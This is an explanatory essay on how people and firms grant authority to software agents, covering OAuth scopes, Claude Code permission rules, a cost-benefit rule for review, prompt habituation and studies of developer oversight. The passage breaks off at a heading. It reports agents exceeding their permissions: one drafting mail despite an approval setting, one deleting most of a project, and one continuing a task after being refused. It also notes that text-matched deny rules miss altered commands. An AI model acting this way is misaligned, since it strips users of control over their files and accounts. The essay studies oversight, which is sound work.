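# How users and firms decide how much authority to give software agents

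## What users and firms hand over, and how to judge the choice

A software agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf. It may copy figures from one office system to another, put appointments in a calendar, answer email or change a website's code. For this it needs access to accounts, files or systems that belong to a person or a firm, and somebody has to decide how much access to give it and how closely to watch what it does. These decisions set the agent's authority, which covers what it may read and do, for how long, and how much it may do without asking.

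Observers disagree about how well people make these decisions. Some think people grant too much authority because refusing is tedious and the risk is hard to see. Others think people adjust sensibly, watching closely where mistakes would be serious and relaxing as they gain experience. Still others think people delegate too little and spend hours doing or checking work that a program could safely do alone. And some doubt that users decide much, since the companies that run the platforms choose the defaults and write the options.

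The evidence on these views comes from three kinds of agent. Robotic process automation (RPA) uses software bots to repeat scripted office tasks through the same screens and logins that people use. Third-party apps connect to a person's existing account with a provider such as Google. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives calendar integration and sending email on the user's behalf as typical uses. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as large language models combined with other software that lets them call and run external tools. The kinds overlap, since a chatbot with access to someone's Gmail is both a third-party app and an AI agent. A firm can read an RPA bot's script before the bot runs, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it works, so the person who grants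 it authority has no list of what it will do.

### The parts of authority

A physiotherapist who works alone might want a program to handle email about appointments, answering patients who write to book, move or cancel.

She first has to decide which data the program may read. Appointment requests arrive in the same inbox as letters from doctors, so a program that can read the mailbox can also read medical details. She then has to decide what the program may do. To answer patients, it needs permission to send mail but not to delete it. She also has to decide how long the program keeps its access, since she may want help for the two weeks of her holiday or permanently. Finally, she has to decide how much of its work to review. The program could draft replies for her to send, send them itself and leave her to check the sent folder in the evening, or send them without anyone checking.

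These choices are independent. A program that can read everything but must ask before sending each email has wide access and little freedom. One that can see only the calendar but can change it without asking has narrow access and a lot of freedom. Teaching slides from UT Austin on coding agents make the same distinction with two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?"

Least privilege is an old guideline for access and actions under which a program should get only the access its task needs. Google applies it to outside developers. Under its *Restricted scope verification* rules, an app that only occasionally sends email for a user should not request full access to the user's mail. Google also divides Gmail access into named bundles, or OAuth scopes. The scope it describes as "Send email on your behalf" lets an app send mail but not read it. A comparison of scopes by the software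 vendor EmailEngine shows that an app with both this scope and a read-only one can read and send messages but cannot move or delete them. That pair would suit the physiotherapist, who has no use for the permanent deletion that the full-mailbox scope would add.

The read-only scope still opens the whole mailbox, including doctors' letters, so users can apply least privilege only as far as the provider's permission bundles allow. Google includes reading mail in its *Restricted Scopes* list, the category with the strictest label, but not the send-only scope. That ranking fits a worry about exposed data better than it fits the physiotherapist's worry that the program will send the wrong thing to the wrong patient.

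### How an OAuth grant works

Before OAuth, a user who wanted an outside app to access her account typically gave the app her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the technical standard that most large providers follow, lists the problems with this. The app had to store the password, often as plain text, and gained far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could cut off one app only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A thief who broke into any one app could reach everything the password protected. An RPA bot that works through an employee's login raises some of the same problems, because it can do whatever that login allows. A firm can instead give a program its own account, such as a Google "service account", which belongs to an application and involves no consent from an individual user.

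OAuth replaces the password with a separate, limited credential for each app. For the physiotherapist and her Gmail account it works as follows.

1. The app sends her browser to Google's authorization server. The request identifies the app, names the scopes it wants and gives the address to which her browser should return.
2. She logs in with Google, so the app never sees her password. A consent screen shows the permissions, and she grants or refuses them.
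3. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the app with an authorization code. The code works once, and the standard recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The app passes the code to the authorization server and proves its own identity. In return it receives an access token and, at the server's discretion, a refresh token.
5. The app presents the access token each time it asks Gmail to do something. Gmail checks that the token is valid and covers the request.

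An app may receive less access than it requests. The standard lets the server ignore part of the requested scope, and Google tells developers to check which scopes the user granted and disable features that need the others. It also advises them to request access only when a feature needs it, such as asking for calendar access when the user presses "Add to Calendar" rather than on installation. But Balash and colleagues still found all-or-nothing consent in popular apps in 2021.

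Duration is harder to see from the consent screen. Google's user access tokens last one hour, according to *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023). The app can then trade a refresh token for a new access token without involving the user, a process the developer guide *Access Token Lifetime* calls seamless. The one-hour limit mainly gives the provider regular chances to refuse renewal. According to the integration company Nango, Google cancels a refresh token after six months without use or, if the token covers Gmail, when the user resets her password. An appointment assistant runs every day, so it would never reach the six-month limit. In May 2026, Watson's *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* proposed an extension to the standard that would let a provider tell the app when the refresh token and the user's authorization run out.

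The physiotherapist can end the app's access by removing it from her Google account, which immediately voids its tokens. In a firm, an administrator can also revoke other users' tokens. Revocation stops further access but does not retrieve mail the app has already copied.

Once the user has consented, the OAuth flow has no step for her to review and approve individual emails. The send-only scope covers both a correct reply to a patient and a reply that contains another patient's diagnosis, and Gmail accepts the token for either.

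### How allow, ask and deny settings differ

AI agents add a second layer that can do this. For example, users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can write standing rules to decide in advance how the agent handles a kind of action. According to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule lets the agent go ahead, an ask rule triggers a permission prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. The software checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. A user who denies every command for a cloud service therefore cannot make an exception for one harmless command by allowing it.

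A permission prompt shows an action and waits for the user's answer, which can settle that action alone or a long series of later ones. Before Claude Code runs a project's tests, for example, the user may see four options: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. The second option saves a rule that applies in later sessions on the same project, whereas an approval to edit files lapses when the session ends. The third option lets a model allow or block later actions in the user's place. Another mode skips prompts altogether, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated environments. Firms can also set rules, and users cannot reverse a deny rule set by their organisation, according to documentation from the University of Vermont.

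The two layers take effect in different places. Google enforces an OAuth scope on its own servers, whatever the app attempts. Claude Code enforces its rules in the program on the user's machine, outside the model, by matching the text of commands. So a rule against "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository, misses the same command written with an extra option in the middle. Anthropic states that such rules are not a security boundary and points users to sandboxing, which limits access to files and the network at a lower level.

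An assistant connected to Gmail has two layers of permission: the OAuth token and the assistant's own settings. Michael and Roesner tested the settings in the Claude chatbot, which offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each Gmail function. With drafting set to "Needs approval", the chatbot created a draft without asking, and they reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026. An unsent draft does little damage, but the user had asked to review the action first and did not get to. The OAuth token could not prevent this because it already allowed drafting. They also found that Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, offered no way to revoke access to a folder within an old session, so access can be harder to revoke than it is with OAuth.

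Neither layer records what the user meant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what its user intended. An agent overreaches when it takes an action or accesses data in a way that is allowed but goes beyond the task. For example, the physiotherapist's assistant would overreach if it read a doctor's letter while looking for a free slot, even if no rule forbade it.

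### A rule for deciding

One way to decide how much freedom to give an agent is to compare the expected gains and losses from letting it act. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program at Microsoft that read a user's incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this service. Let G be the gain from acting when the user wants the service, compared with doing nothing, and L the loss from acting when she does not. Acting is better than doing nothing when the probability exceeds L / (L + G). If the loss is nine times the gain, the program should be more than 90% sure before it acts. The program can also ask the user. A needless question usually does less harm than a wrong action, but asking before a right action wastes some time. The program should therefore do nothing when the probability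 is below a lower threshold, act when it is above an upper one, and ask when it is between the two.

Horvitz's uncertainty concerned what the user wanted. For decisions about authority it is useful to put harm at the centre. Let B be the benefit of an action, p the probability that it causes harm and L the loss if it does. Letting the agent act without review is better than not delegating when

B > p × L.

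A review may do better still. Its catch rate, c, is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that the reviewer refuses. Its cost, K, includes the reviewer's time and the value lost through wrongful refusals, which block actions that were safe and within the task. A review is worth adding when

c × p × L > K.

The first test compares unreviewed delegation with no delegation, and the second compares unreviewed delegation with reviewed delegation. An action that fails the first test is still worth delegating under review if B exceeds the harm that review misses plus the cost of checking: B > (1 − c) × p × L + K.

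The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume that the physiotherapist catches 60% of harmful emails and wrongly refuses 2% of good ones.

| | Confirming an appointment | Sending a patient's record to an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (B) | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| Probability of harm (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Loss if harm occurs (L) | $500 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss without review (p × L) | $0.50 | $20.00 |
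| Expected loss that review prevents (c × p × L) | $0.30 | $12.00 |
| Cost of review (K): time plus wrongful refusals | $0.40 + $0.04 | $1.00 + $0.10 |

The assistant should confirm appointments without review, because the benefit exceeds the expected loss and checking would cost 44 cents to prevent 30 cents of harm. If it sends records without review, the expected loss is $20, far more than the $5 benefit. Review costs $1.10 and prevents $12 of that loss, but the remaining $8 plus the cost of review is still more than the benefit. She should send records herself unless she can find a reviewer that catches a little over 80% of harmful cases.

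The hard part for the physiotherapist is estimating p, L and c. L depends on whether she can undo the action, which is one reason Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to make reversibility clearer. The catch rate may fall as prompts accumulate and people look less carefully, a decline known as permission fatigue. It can also be low from the start, as in an experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, where people explicitly approved most of the overreach. The rule also treats a frequent small loss like a rare ruinous one of the same average size, so a sole trader who could not survive the ruinous loss has good reason to be stricter than the rule suggests.

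The same comparison helps to choose between reviewers. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion for whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and the harms of wrong ones, and the prior probability of failure. A low miss rate alone is not enough to choose a reviewer, because one that rejects every action has no misses but also rejects all the sound actions.

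### Misuse, disuse and luck

People rarely do such sums, but a fair test of their choices is whether they move in the right direction. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Applied to authority, calibration is how closely authority and scrutiny follow the actual risk of the agent's actions. Lee and See distinguish this from resolution, which is how finely trust separates more capable automation from less capable. A user who gives every app the same moderate access may be about right on average and still have poor resolution, giving some apps too much access and others too little.

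Poor calibration can mean relying on automation too much or too little. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these errors misuse and disuse, and researchers still use the terms. Misuse leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result. A firm that assigns one employee to approve hundreds of bot actions a day would come close to abuse in this sense.

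False alarms are a common cause of disuse. In the invented example, one of 1,000 appointment emails is harmful, and the reviewer has a 60% chance of stopping it. The reviewer also wrongly refuses 2% of the good emails, or about 20, so only about one refusal in 34 is correct. Someone who sees this every day may reasonably switch the reviewer off or give up on the assistant. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and omissions without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

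Misuse and disuse describe decisions, and a decision can be bad even if nothing goes wrong. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes misuse and disuse to errors in choosing, such as overlooking an alternative or misjudging what each option was worth. If the physiotherapist lets her assistant send patients' records without review, on the figures above she loses $15 on average each time, after counting the benefit. Yet she has a 60% chance of sending 50 records without a mishap, and by then she may feel sure that she chose well. A sound decision to delegate can also lead to a loss, for example if an appointment confirmation goes wrong on the first day. Accident counts are therefore weak evidence of how well people delegate, particularly when harm is rare. A more informative test is to vary the risk of what an agent asks for and see whether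 people refuse the riskier requests more often.

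## The case that people grant too much

Many researchers who study how people use security software would expect permission prompts to fail such a test. They argue that people learn to approve prompts without reading them, because nearly every prompt concerns something harmless, and skipping the reading saves time and almost never leads to harm. After a few hundred prompts, approving becomes a habit. A dangerous request looks much like the others, so users approve it too, although they would have refused it if they had read it.

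People gain less from refusing an agent's request than from approving it. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals an agent continued the task another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the intended limit.

If the argument is right, adding prompts can make people less safe. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions a week, ten of them harmful. If it asks for approval of every action, its user may get so tired of prompts that she refuses only two of the harmful ones. If it asks about only the 100 riskiest, two harmful actions may go ahead without a prompt, but she might still be reading the prompts and refuse five of the other eight.

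### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment that used brain scans to measure habituation to security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centre dropped when people saw a warning a second time and kept dropping with each repetition. Attention recovered after a period without warnings, and changing a warning's appearance countered the decline.

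The scans measured how people's brains responded to the warnings, which is only part of a decision. Someone who recognises a familiar message may not need to look at it as closely to respond correctly. Permission fatigue may also have causes other than habituation. Salerno and colleagues suggest that people may repeatedly approve requests because they are under pressure to deliver work. Changing a prompt's appearance might regain their attention, but it would not give a hurried developer more time.

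### Licence agreements, phones and browsers

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, studied whether people carry the habit of accepting from one kind of dialog to another. They showed a consent dialog in 12 versions to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording, and buttons suggesting that the choice was voluntary, made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell suggested that years of licence agreements had accustomed people to accepting blindly. Sauro, in *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, quotes their finding that more than half of users spent under eight seconds on the dialog, too little to read it. In Sauro's own data on about 2,500 software users, the median time on a licence page was six seconds.

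Sauro points out that accepting a licence unread isn't a serious mistake when the only alternative is to go without the software. The habit becomes a problem when people also accept dialogs unread where refusing is a real option.

Android phones once listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could classify, four (17%) looked, ten knew about the list but did not look, and ten had never noticed it.

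Few people understood the list of permissions. Only eight of 302 survey respondents (3%) got all three multiple-choice questions about permissions completely right, although the marking was strict and about half of all answers were at least partly right. Many of the mistakes were overestimates of what an app could do. Of 21 people in the observed group whose app could not send text messages, 11 thought it could. Someone who believes that every app gets broad powers has little reason to read a new app's permissions.

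These results are better evidence that people overlook permissions than that repetition teaches them to. Three of the ten who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it. Felt and colleagues saw this as possible warning fatigue, since about 90% of apps displayed permission warnings. But the ten who had never noticed the list can't have stopped reading it. Still, five of the 25 could describe an app they had turned down because of its permissions.

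In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that the Chrome and Firefox browsers displayed during ordinary use, and found that people heed some of them. Malware warnings concern sites that could infect a computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that try to trick visitors, for example into giving up a password. SSL warnings appear when the browser cannot verify a site's identity. The table gives the share of warnings that users overrode to continue to the site. The Firefox SSL figure comes from a test version of the browser.

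| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct. SSL warnings were much less reliable because a badly configured site could trigger one, and earlier research had found false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular SSL sites. So people most often overrode the least reliable type of warning, which seems to reflect good judgment as much as fatigue.

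Akhawe and Felt found signs of fatigue within Chrome's SSL warnings. Users overrode the most common kind 82% of the time, typically in about 1.7 seconds. They overrode warnings about expired certificates, which were about a third as common, 57% of the time and took about a second longer. But people who keep seeing the same error may also have learned that it is usually harmless, and researchers cannot tell that knowledge from inattention by counting clicks.

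Design also affected whether users heeded warnings. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, gave Chrome's SSL warning plainer text and a bright button for the safe choice. After the new design was released, users heeded 62% of warnings, up from 37%, although comprehension remained low.

These studies give more reason to worry about permission prompts than about warnings in general. The browser warnings that people heeded most were almost always right, but a coding agent may ask all day for permission to edit files and run tests, and the right answer is nearly always yes.

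### What Claude Code users approve

The published figures on Claude Code are roughly what the argument would predict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published later that year in August, put the figure at 97%. Anthropic does not explain the increase, which may reflect a change in the agent or in the mix of commands rather than growing carelessness.

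The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, and Anthropic suggests that they are examining plans more closely than permission prompts. But the two rejection rates are only loosely comparable, because users can reject a plan to get a better one, whereas a request to run a project's tests leaves little to improve.

Users' settings are more worrying than single approvals because they cover actions the user has not yet seen. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every such command. Another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly the same because an agent can put any instruction into a Python script. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether these are shares of all active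 users or only of those who had written rules, so between a quarter and a half of users had in effect allowed everything.

Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

The broad rules are hard to reconcile with least privilege, since a user who is tired of approving test runs could allow only the test command. The other figures are harder to interpret. A user who sensibly clicks "don't ask again" for one harmless command still counts toward the 62%. Anthropic recommends isolated environments for sessions with prompts off, but does not report how many of those sessions ran in one. It also had a reason to present manual approval as failing, because both posts promote auto mode, which replaces the user with an automated reviewer.

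Developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. This suggests that the lapse is specific to approval prompts, since these people were careful with code. But the 61% would include a developer who often approves file reads without close review but checks every deletion. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of practices that worried them, approved without close review more often than the rest. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

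Neither source follows the same person over time, as a test of habituation should. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this for a related task in *Habituation at the Gate*, tracking 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the months of the study. The reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review on the agents' code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

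Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this. They argue that reviewers who had only gained well-founded trust would have approved more but inspected as closely as before. However, comments are a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code. Reviewers comment mostly when they find something to fix, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the study did not directly measure whether the code improved.

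### Files that agents damaged

Approving requests without reading them matters only if some of the approved actions cause damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They took 205 from GitHub issues, where people report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security vulnerabilities. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated impact.

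User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 the user had auto-approve on, and in 31 the prompt did not contain enough information for a sound decision, with a few reports in both groups. One prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so a user could not tell from the prompt what she was approving. Such cases support the view that people grant too much, but not that habituation is the reason.

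In another case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent kept this wider authority after the task was done, and later deleted 90% of the project. Losses like this can be permanent. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user could recover from the harm, 40% were unrecoverable.

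Zhong and colleagues attribute 168 reports at least partly to mistakes by the AI model and 218 at least partly to failures in the software around it, such as filters that block one delete command and miss another. A report can have several causes, and users were not the most frequent one.

The reports also don't show how risky auto-approve is, because people report disasters and not sessions where nothing went wrong. Auto-approve contributed to about 28% of the reported incidents. If a similar share of all sessions used it, as the Claude Code figure of 25% might suggest, the reports would be no evidence that auto-approve is more dangerous than answering prompts. If only 5% of sessions used it, they would suggest that it is several times more dangerous. Zhong and colleagues' collection doesn't show which share is closer, because it has no count of sessions and covers 13 products.

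### Why a high approval rate proves little

The same problem affects the 97% figure. Suppose 99% of requests are safe and within the task. Out of 1,000 requests, a perfect reviewer would approve 990 and refuse ten. A user who approves 97% refuses 30. Even if those 30 include all ten that should be refused, she has also blocked 20 that she should have allowed, so her approval rate is too low.

The same rate is also compatible with a user who catches nothing. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate and w the share of safe requests that the user wrongly refuses. The share of all requests that she refuses, r, is

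r = h × c + (1 − h) × w.

If a user refuses 3% of an agent's requests and 1% of the requests are harmful, she could be catching anywhere from none to all of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 requests, she might refuse all ten harmful ones and 20 safe ones, or she might refuse 30 safe ones and approve all ten harmful ones.

An approval rate shows that users are missing harmful requests only when those requests outnumber refusals. The share of harmful requests that users catch can be no higher than the refusal rate divided by the share of all requests that are harmful. If users approved 97% of requests and 10% were harmful, they would catch at most 30% of the harmful ones, because they would refuse only 3% of all requests. Anthropic gives no figure for the share that is harmful, and it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

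Approval rates also depend on how often the software prompts the user. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site after a warning but proceeds past the warning on another, which they visit nine times. Firefox saved the exception by default, so it would record two warnings and an override rate of 50%. Chrome showed the warning on every visit, so it would record ten warnings and a rate of 90%. Likewise, the approval rate for Claude Code excludes every later command that a user has allowed by choosing "don't ask again".

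This objection is weaker against broad standing rules. Approving a safe command without reading it allows nothing unsafe, but a rule that allows every Python script also covers scripts the agent has not written yet, and the safety of past requests is only a rough guide to whether those will be safe. The rule may still be reasonable on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it.

### Evidence that could show it

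Researchers can directly measure how often people catch dangerous requests by planting some among ordinary ones and counting refusals, as Anthropic did in an experiment with dangerous commands. If people refused dangerous requests no more often than harmless ones, their approvals would involve no judgement of risk. To isolate the effect of habituation, researchers would also need to randomly vary how many harmless requests each person answered before the dangerous one.

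They could also draw a random sample of requests from real sessions, both approved and refused, and ask experts to judge each against the task the user had set. That would give an estimate of h as well as c. The experts would need to see the conversation, because deleting a folder may be what one user wanted but overreach for another. If 1% of requests are harmful, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten harmful ones, so the study would have to be large.

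The most useful way to judge a standing rule is to compare what it allows with what the agent's tasks have needed. A developer whose agent has run only the project's tests for six months does not need a rule that lets it run any Python code. A study of whether such broad rules lead to more damage would have to compare sessions where similarly valuable work is at risk, since people may turn off prompts mainly on projects they would not mind losing.

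## The case that people adjust oversight to risk and experience

Users who turn off permission prompts may still be supervising the agent in another way, so a fall in approvals doesn't necessarily mean neglect. On this view, people approve each step at first because they don't yet know what the agent does well. As they learn, they let it run but watch it, and step in when it goes off course. They still approve individual steps where a mistake would be serious.

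The idea is older than AI agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) starts from Sheridan's account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result, with no stage for approving every movement. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they had supervised the agents. They derived seven stages of supervision from these sessions: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing work by hand and updating reusable instructions.

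Whether a user can watch an agent instead of approving each action depends on how fast the action takes effect and whether the user can undo it. Suppose an agent makes 60 edits to a copy of a website's code. If the developer takes ten seconds to approve each edit, she spends ten minutes and judges each one without seeing those that follow. If she lets the agent finish, she might read all the changes together in five minutes and discard them if they are wrong. The physiotherapist can't do this with email, because her assistant sends a message in a second, too fast for her to interrupt, and she can't take it back when she checks the sent folder in the evening. So if people supervise well, they should relax their oversight with experience mainly for actions they can undo.

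### What Anthropic measured

The main evidence for this view is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which uses data from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions and link them to a user's earlier ones. The API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own products, covers thousands of customers' agents, but Anthropic sees only one tool call (a single action, such as running a command or sending a message) at a time. The findings on experience therefore come only from Claude Code.

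Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work from a user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed.

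Most turns are short enough to watch. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed during the study. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic sees the long turns as one sign that users could give agents more freedom. But few people will watch for 45 minutes, so overseeing such long turns depends on limits set in advance and a check at the end.

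Supervision also depends on the agent stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied sessions that open-source developers had agreed to make public. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, much less often than in Anthropic's data, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. These developers were early adopters of a tool for logging sessions, and the two teams may have counted questions differently. Still, users who rely on the agent to ask for clarification may find that it rarely does.

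Developers corrected the agent far more often after a turn than during one. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, for example by reporting that the result was broken. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found a similar pattern in interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers planned the work with the agent, split it into small tasks and reviewed the output, but rarely watched the agent live. One found that correcting an agent midway did not work and had to restart with a new prompt. The interviews date from summer 2025, when agents were less capable, but they suggest that many people who stop approving actions review the results afterwards instead of watching the agent work. Reviewing afterwards works for code, which a developer can discard, but not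 for an email that has already been sent.

Users also pay attention to plans. In Baumann and colleagues' data, 14.7% of interrupted turns broke off just as the agent moved from planning to execution, a step that accounts for only 0.1% of all tool calls. Some of these users may simply have been declining the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of planning decisions but only 20% of execution decisions. Supervising is easier during planning because the agent has not changed anything yet. It protects the user only if the agent then follows the plan, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers assumed it would.

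### What more interruptions mean

A user may interrupt more because she is watching more closely or because the agent is going wrong more often. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may go wrong more often for experienced users because they may take on harder tasks. The invented figures below show why the difference matters, assuming that users interrupt only turns that are going wrong.

| Per 100 turns | New user | Experienced user who watches more closely | Experienced user with harder tasks |
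|---|---|---|---|
| Turns that go wrong | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Faulty turns the user misses | 5 | 1 | 9 |

Both experienced users interrupt nine turns in 100, but only the first has become a much better supervisor. The second still catches only half of the faulty turns and now misses nearly twice as many as before.

Anthropic's figures on its own staff are similarly ambiguous. Between August and December, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic reads this fall as a sign of progress and the rise in interventions among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both readings may be right, since the agent improved over those months, but if a fall and a rise can both be good signs, the number of interventions does not measure how good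 the supervision is.

Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. A misunderstood task or wrong direction was named as a reason for intervening by 65%, and a risky or destructive command by 34%. Someone watching for misunderstandings may also notice a dangerous command, but has to do so before the command finishes.

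It is also unclear whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Both rates rise with experience, but they are averages across users. Some experienced users may auto-approve everything and never look, while others approve each step and interrupt often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of the work uninterrupted. That is not alarming if most of the work is going well, but it is also consistent with many users not watching.

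Anthropic could narrow this down by comparing how often the same users interrupt with auto-approve on and off. To tell whether users interrupt more because they are watching closely or because the tasks are harder, experts would need to judge a random sample of turns, including uninterrupted ones, and record which went wrong and how soon the user stepped in. Even then, a session log would not show who was paying attention. Park and colleagues list waiting separately from monitoring, but a developer who watches without interrupting leaves the same record as one who has left the desk.

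### Who becomes an experienced user

People who reach 750 sessions are not typical of everyone who signs up. Anthropic's figures on experience cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends.

The share of auto-approved sessions could therefore double without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 100 people start using an agent. Sixty never use auto-approve, and 40 use it in half their sessions. If everyone has the same number of sessions, 20% of sessions run on auto-approve. If 50 of the 60 who never use it then stop using the agent, the share rises to 40%. Claude Code's default of manual approval may also have contributed, since some users may have wanted auto-approve from the start but taken a while to switch it on.

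Following the same users over time would show how many change. The survey by Salerno and colleagues suggests that some do, for different reasons. Of the respondents, 31.8% said they oversaw an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, which is sensible if the new tasks resemble the old ones, and 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. As with browser warnings, this could reflect learning or fatigue.

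Anthropic's later study partly separates the effect of experience from the choice of tasks. A model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. Claude took about 12 actions per prompt from an expert and five per prompt from a novice. After Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions, compared with 140% before the controls. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from who the experts are and what they work on.

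The more expert users also got better results. With similar controls, 15% of novice sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. This fits the idea that people who understand the work can safely let an agent do more of it. But the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so good supervision is partly built into the rating. Success is also different from safety, because an agent can read private files while successfully completing a task.

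In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, with its automated reviewer, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Figures on auto-approval after that change will be weaker evidence of what users choose. Data on whether users switch back to manual approval for riskier projects would be more informative.

### Whether freedom falls as risk rises

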